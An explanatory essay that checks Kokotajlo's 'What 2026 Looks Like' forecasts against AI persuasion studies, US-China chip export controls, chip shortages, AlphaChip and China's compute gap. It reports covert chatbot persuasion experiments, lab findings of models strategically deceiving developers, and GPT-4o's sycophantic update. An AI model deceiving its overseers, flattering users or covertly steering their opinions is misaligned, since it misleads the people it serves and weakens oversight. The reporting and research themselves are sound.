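The story's methods of persuasion were also technically possible. In an experiment before the 2024 American election, researchers had chatbots argue for Harris or Trump. PsyPost reported that a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale and made some Trump supporters warmer towards Harris. A typical campaign advertisement has a considerably smaller effect.

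*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which British participants discussed political issues with chatbots. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, notes that training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than making it bigger did. This supports Kokotajlo's idea of using measured changes of opinion as a training signal. Tailoring arguments to each person's views and background made them only slightly more persuasive.

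Newer models are even more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers, mainly because they could produce more information quickly. After coaching, the human experts matched an AI that had to write at human speed and length. The AI was also nearly three times as good as canvassers at raising money for Save the Children, although Linch points out that the donations were fractions of a pound.

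AI persuasion had little visible effect in real elections, and Simon and Tadepalli both think the main obstacle is getting voters' attention. Researchers pay participants to read what the chatbot writes, whereas a campaign has to find voters who are willing to listen. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is modest because campaigns still have to pay to reach people, however cheaply AI produces the arguments.

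Campaigns ran into this problem in the American midterm elections of 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how some of them tried AI text messages, at times to persuade voters. According to Tadepalli, 1.7 per cent of the voters one campaign targeted replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

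Tadepalli also argues from the election results. Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the $187 million or more that campaigns spent on AI-generated advertisements, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because so many things move an election that a four-point swing towards the Democrats could easily hide a one-point effect in the other direction.

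Experiments count against the idea that chatbots nudge their users' opinions, though such chatbots wouldn't need to win attention, because people already talk to them every day. In work behind *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), chatbots moved people's opinions when researchers told the chatbots to argue for a side, but the researchers found no meaningful shift when the chatbots simply gave information.

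Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closest to testing what Kokotajlo had described. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

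An effect of 1 point could still do harm if a company pushed hundreds of millions of users in the same direction, since Trump won the popular vote in 2024 by only about 1.5 points. An economic policy may also come up rarely in everyday chats, so the result is weak evidence about a chatbot that steers people towards the topic. But a company that trained its chatbot on changes in users' opinions, as in the story, would have a very weak signal to work with. Kokotajlo told Collier that measuring such changes would be a substantial technical problem. He doesn't think the companies are doing it, partly because no whistleblower has said so.

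### Deception and flattery

Kokotajlo wrote that the AIs of 2024 "don't do any clever deceptions of humans". In December 2024, researchers at several organisations reported that leading models sometimes strategically deceived their developers in laboratory tests. Nobody documented similar deception in ordinary use that year, so the prediction holds there, but the word "any" made it too strong.

His example of an obvious failure, the chatbot that stalls because its developers reward long conversations, came closer to what happened. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and praise even their bad ideas, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. As in the story, the developers had trained on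 a rough measure of what users liked and got behaviour they did not want, though it was so blatant that they noticed quickly.

The flattery was harder to catch than stalling would have been. Before the release, some of OpenAI's testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because users in its trials seemed to like it. Kokotajlo told Collier that such flattery shows up in the pattern of a model's behaviour over many conversations, not in any particular sentence. He had also heard from someone at OpenAI that its product teams were basically training ChatGPT to keep users and sell them better subscriptions. That claim is second-hand, and OpenAI said in August 2025 that it does not measure success by time spent with ChatGPT. The same month, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. So many users complained about losing the older model, which many found warmer, that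 OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

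## Did the United States and China fight over chips, and did the shortage end?

The United States and China did fight over chips, as Kokotajlo predicted for 2024, but the fight began more than a year before 2024 started. The table lists the main measures up to January 2025, based on the two governments' own rules and notices.

| Date | Country | What the measure restricted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Advanced AI chips such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and tools and American expertise for Chinese fabs that make advanced chips |
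| October 2023 | United States | The slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule, and sales to more countries through which chips might reach China |
| September 2024 | United States | Chinese semiconductors, through a tariff that would rise from 25 to 50 per cent in January 2025 |
| 2 December 2024 | United States | High-bandwidth memory, 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and most American technology for 140 more organisations, nearly all Chinese |
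| 3 December 2024 | China | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States, with stricter checks on graphite |
| January 2025 | United States | AI chips for most of the world, through limits per country, and the weights (learned parameters) of the most powerful unpublished models |

The 2022 rule required exporters to get a license for any chip that exceeded a set computing speed and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. The government would normally refuse licenses for China. Nvidia kept the computing speed of its A100 and H100, cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold these versions in China as the A800 and H800. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the connection test, which brought both chips under the ban. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed but faster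 memory, so it is poor for training models but quite good for running them.

The December 2024 controls targeted China's own AI chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Without it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. China responded the next day. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

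### Reversals and a truce

Both governments have since withdrawn some of these measures. In May 2025, the Trump administration dropped the January rule two days before companies had to comply. It stopped sales of the H20 to China in April and let them resume three months later, as Becher (2025) describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to allow Nvidia's sales so that China would ship critical materials again. In December 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the much faster H200, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue.

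China suspended its mineral ban in November 2025, after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce. The suspension now runs to 27 January 2027, as Xinhua reported in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on selling goods with military uses to the American armed forces remains in force.

The United States still bans sales of its best AI chips to China, and in November 2026 it extended its controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The controls had previously covered shipping chips to China but not using them over the internet. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) explains that foreign data centres must now identify their end users if they serve companies in China and certain other countries. Exporters also face additional license requirements for Indonesia,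 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. China said the rule broke the truce, but a week later it extended the suspension of its mineral ban.

### Was the forecast late?

Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, and Collier both counted the chip battle as a prediction that came true about two years early. That is a little harsh, because Kokotajlo wrote that China and the United States "are in" a chip battle in 2024, which was true, and did not say when it had started. But he used the word "now" and mentioned no such battle in his predictions for 2022 and 2023, which suggests that he thought of it as fairly new.

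It was also a fairly easy prediction. By August 2021 the United States had imposed a 25 per cent tariff on Chinese semiconductors for three years, had put Huawei on its trade blacklist and had stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making Huawei's chips. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that this trend would continue. He did not predict the important change of 2022, when the United States moved from targeting particular companies to trying to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China altogether.

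### Which shortage?

Kokotajlo expected new fabs, not weaker demand, to ease the chip shortage, but he didn't say which chips were short. In August 2021 most readers would have thought of the general shortage that began in 2020, when people stuck at home bought laptops and games consoles, and carmakers that had cancelled their chip orders found the factories full. That shortage was largely over by 2023, mainly because demand for phones and computers fell after the pandemic, which was the explanation Kokotajlo had ruled out. World chip sales dropped by about 8 per cent that year.

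AI chips, however, remained scarce. Analysts at the bank UBS said the wait for an Nvidia H100 fell in early 2024 from 8–11 months to 3–4 months, but by that autumn Nvidia had reportedly sold a year's supply of its next generation of chips, Blackwell. Two of the main bottlenecks were outside the fabs that make processors, so building more of those fabs would not have fixed them. The first was advanced packaging, in which TSMC mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon that connects them. TSMC was doubling its packaging capacity and still could not meet demand. The second was high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix, the leading supplier, said in May 2024 that it had sold all of its HBM output for 2024 and nearly all for 2025.

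The industry did build new fabs, though estimates of how many vary. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Spicer used Wikipedia to count seven that had opened between 2022 and 2024. He thought three could make chips relevant to AI and none could make the most advanced ones. His count is almost certainly too low. In January 2024 the industry association SEMI listed 82 fabs opened or planned for those three years, including 42 in 2024. Some of those openings were delayed, and many of the fabs, particularly in China, were for older kinds of chips. Kokotajlo's prediction of "lots of new fabs" was therefore closer to the truth than Spicer's score suggests, but most of the new fabs were not the kind AI companies needed.

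TSMC's first plant in Arizona is the best test of the claim about advanced chips. TSMC announced it in 2020 for production in 2024, postponed it to 2025, but then started volume production in the last quarter of 2024. So Collier was mistaken when she told Kokotajlo that she didn't think any new fab was producing that year. The plant uses a process from the same family as those used to make the H100 and Blackwell. TSMC had been making chips with a more advanced process in Taiwan since late 2022, so Spicer was right if "most advanced" means the newest process, but wrong if it means the chips that AI companies were waiting for. The plant came too late to ease the shortage in 2024. Nvidia did not get its first Blackwell wafer from Arizona until October 2025, and finished wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

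When Kokotajlo conceded his mistake about fabs, he said his predictions were "insufficiently quantitative" to show how wrong he had been. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that his story had also said there would be no self-driving cars. A better answer was in the story's account of 2026, where there is a new shortage, money pours into fabs, and "it takes time to build them".

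In the story, the fabs catch up with demand before that shortage begins. The shortage did arrive, but the fabs had never caught up. Memory chips are the scarcest. According to the manufacturer Micron, a gigabyte of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in AI chips takes about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so making more HBM leaves much less memory for phones and computers. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers, and in 2026 the memory shortage raised the price of ordinary electronics.

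### Hardware progress and AI-designed chips

Kokotajlo predicted that the battle over chips would not slow overall hardware progress much, and he was right. Epoch AI has tracked the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre since August 2024, when the record was equivalent to about 80,000 H100 chips. The record passed 300,000 the following June and has doubled every seven months on average. Epoch AI also estimates that the combined computing power of all Nvidia chips in use grew about 2.3-fold a year between 2019 and 2024, a period that includes two years of strict export controls.

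These figures partly measure how much money companies spent. Performance per dollar measures the technology more directly, and Epoch AI's figures show it improving by about 30 per cent a year. Kokotajlo expected faster progress. In *What 2026 looks like*, better hardware makes computing for large training runs ten times cheaper between 2020 and 2025, whereas five years at 30 per cent make it 3.7 times cheaper. Developers also began to train with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the speed on recent chips and brings the total improvement to about sevenfold. There is little reason to think the controls caused the remaining gap, because Nvidia and TSMC kept their access to the best tools and China supplied only about 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025.

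Part of Kokotajlo's explanation was that AI would help design chips, reducing the human talent and time needed and so making it easier for newcomers to enter the industry. AI could already do some of this work. In June 2021, two months before he posted the story, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in *Nature*, describing a method Google now calls AlphaChip.

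AlphaChip does one step of chip design, called floorplanning, which is arranging large components, mostly blocks of memory, so that the wires between them are short and uncrowded. It places the components one at a time, then receives a reward that is higher for shorter wires and less crowding. Reinforcement learning makes the choices behind good layouts more likely. AlphaChip trains on earlier chips before it starts on a new one. The 2021 paper reported that it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts in under six hours, while the experts needed months. In 2024 Google said it had used AlphaChip in three generations of its own AI chips. On the latest, Trillium, AlphaChip laid out 25 blocks with wires about 6 per cent shorter than in the human versions.

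Other researchers doubt that AlphaChip beats older software. A team at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that commercial tools and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the improvements, generally did better. Igor Markov, an engineer at the design-software company Synopsys, reached a similar conclusion in 2024 and criticised the lack of released data for checking the original paper. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean of Google replied that the San Diego team had not first trained the method on earlier chips, had used far less computing power and had tested on outdated designs. *Nature* investigated the paper and did not retract it.

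The objection about practice is serious, because the method is meant to learn from earlier chips. But the evidence from Google's recent chips comes from Google, and it compares AlphaChip with human engineers, not with the best rival software. Google is unlikely to keep using a method that makes its chips worse, but its continued use doesn't show that the method is better than the alternatives.

The dispute matters little for the forecast, because Kokotajlo called the overall effect "small but growing", and even Google's own figures show only a modest gain in one step of chip design. His idea about newcomers held up less well. Huawei already had the engineers to design an AI chip, but it lacked the equipment to make enough good ones and the memory to put beside them, and floorplanning software supplies neither. Collier told Kokotajlo that he had overestimated AI's effect on chip design, and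 Kokotajlo agreed.

### Did the controls slow China?

Kokotajlo did not say whether China would fall behind, which could happen even if overall progress continued. He said almost nothing about competition between American and Chinese models. He named OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind as the companies building the largest models in 2022. In his 2024, China fights over chips, uses propaganda and threatens Taiwan, but nothing in the story suggests a Chinese company like DeepSeek, which released one of the world's best openly available models in the last week of 2024.

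Many people took that model, DeepSeek-V3, as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. The run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. Because the connections between H800s were slower, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication, and had the chips keep computing while data moved between them.

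With V3, DeepSeek showed that a very good team could do a great deal with limited hardware. But the gap in the first rule had let it buy the chips it used, so V3 is little evidence of how well the tighter 2023 rule works. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. SemiAnalysis later reported that DeepSeek still ran its models mostly on Western hardware, and that using Huawei's chips had delayed the training of its next model. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

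Some of them got the chips by smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that Chinese trade data put server imports from Malaysia at $3.8 billion for the fifteen months to June 2025, at prices typical of AI servers, while Malaysian data put exports to China at only $0.6 billion. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. Renting chips abroad may matter more than smuggling. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, another think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips.

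Even with these sources, China has far less computing power than the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15 per cent, based on where the machines were located rather than who used them.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives a more recent estimate for a single site, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite photographs to work out how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7 per cent of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest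 in the world. The world's largest AI data centre was almost exactly Horinger's size in August 2024, so Horinger is a little over two years behind.

Huawei's total sales suggest that looking at one site isn't misleading, even though China might spread its chips more widely than American companies do. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips, each worth 0.76 of an H100, and 600,000 of the weaker 910B. The 910Cs add up to about 690,000 H100-equivalents. A 910B has roughly half the power of a 910C, so the total for both is about 920,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 1.1 million at Colossus 2 alone.

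China was behind in chipmaking long before 2022, so the controls did not create the whole gap. But they stopped Chinese companies from simply buying Nvidia's best chips, and the smuggling and renting show how much those companies wanted them. Huawei can't yet make enough chips to replace them. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's output at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's in total computing power. Memory is the tightest limit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories increase production. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

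American policy could close part of the gap sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants to keep the controls, calculated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would supply AI computing power that China's own factories could not match until at least 2028, and perhaps 2029.
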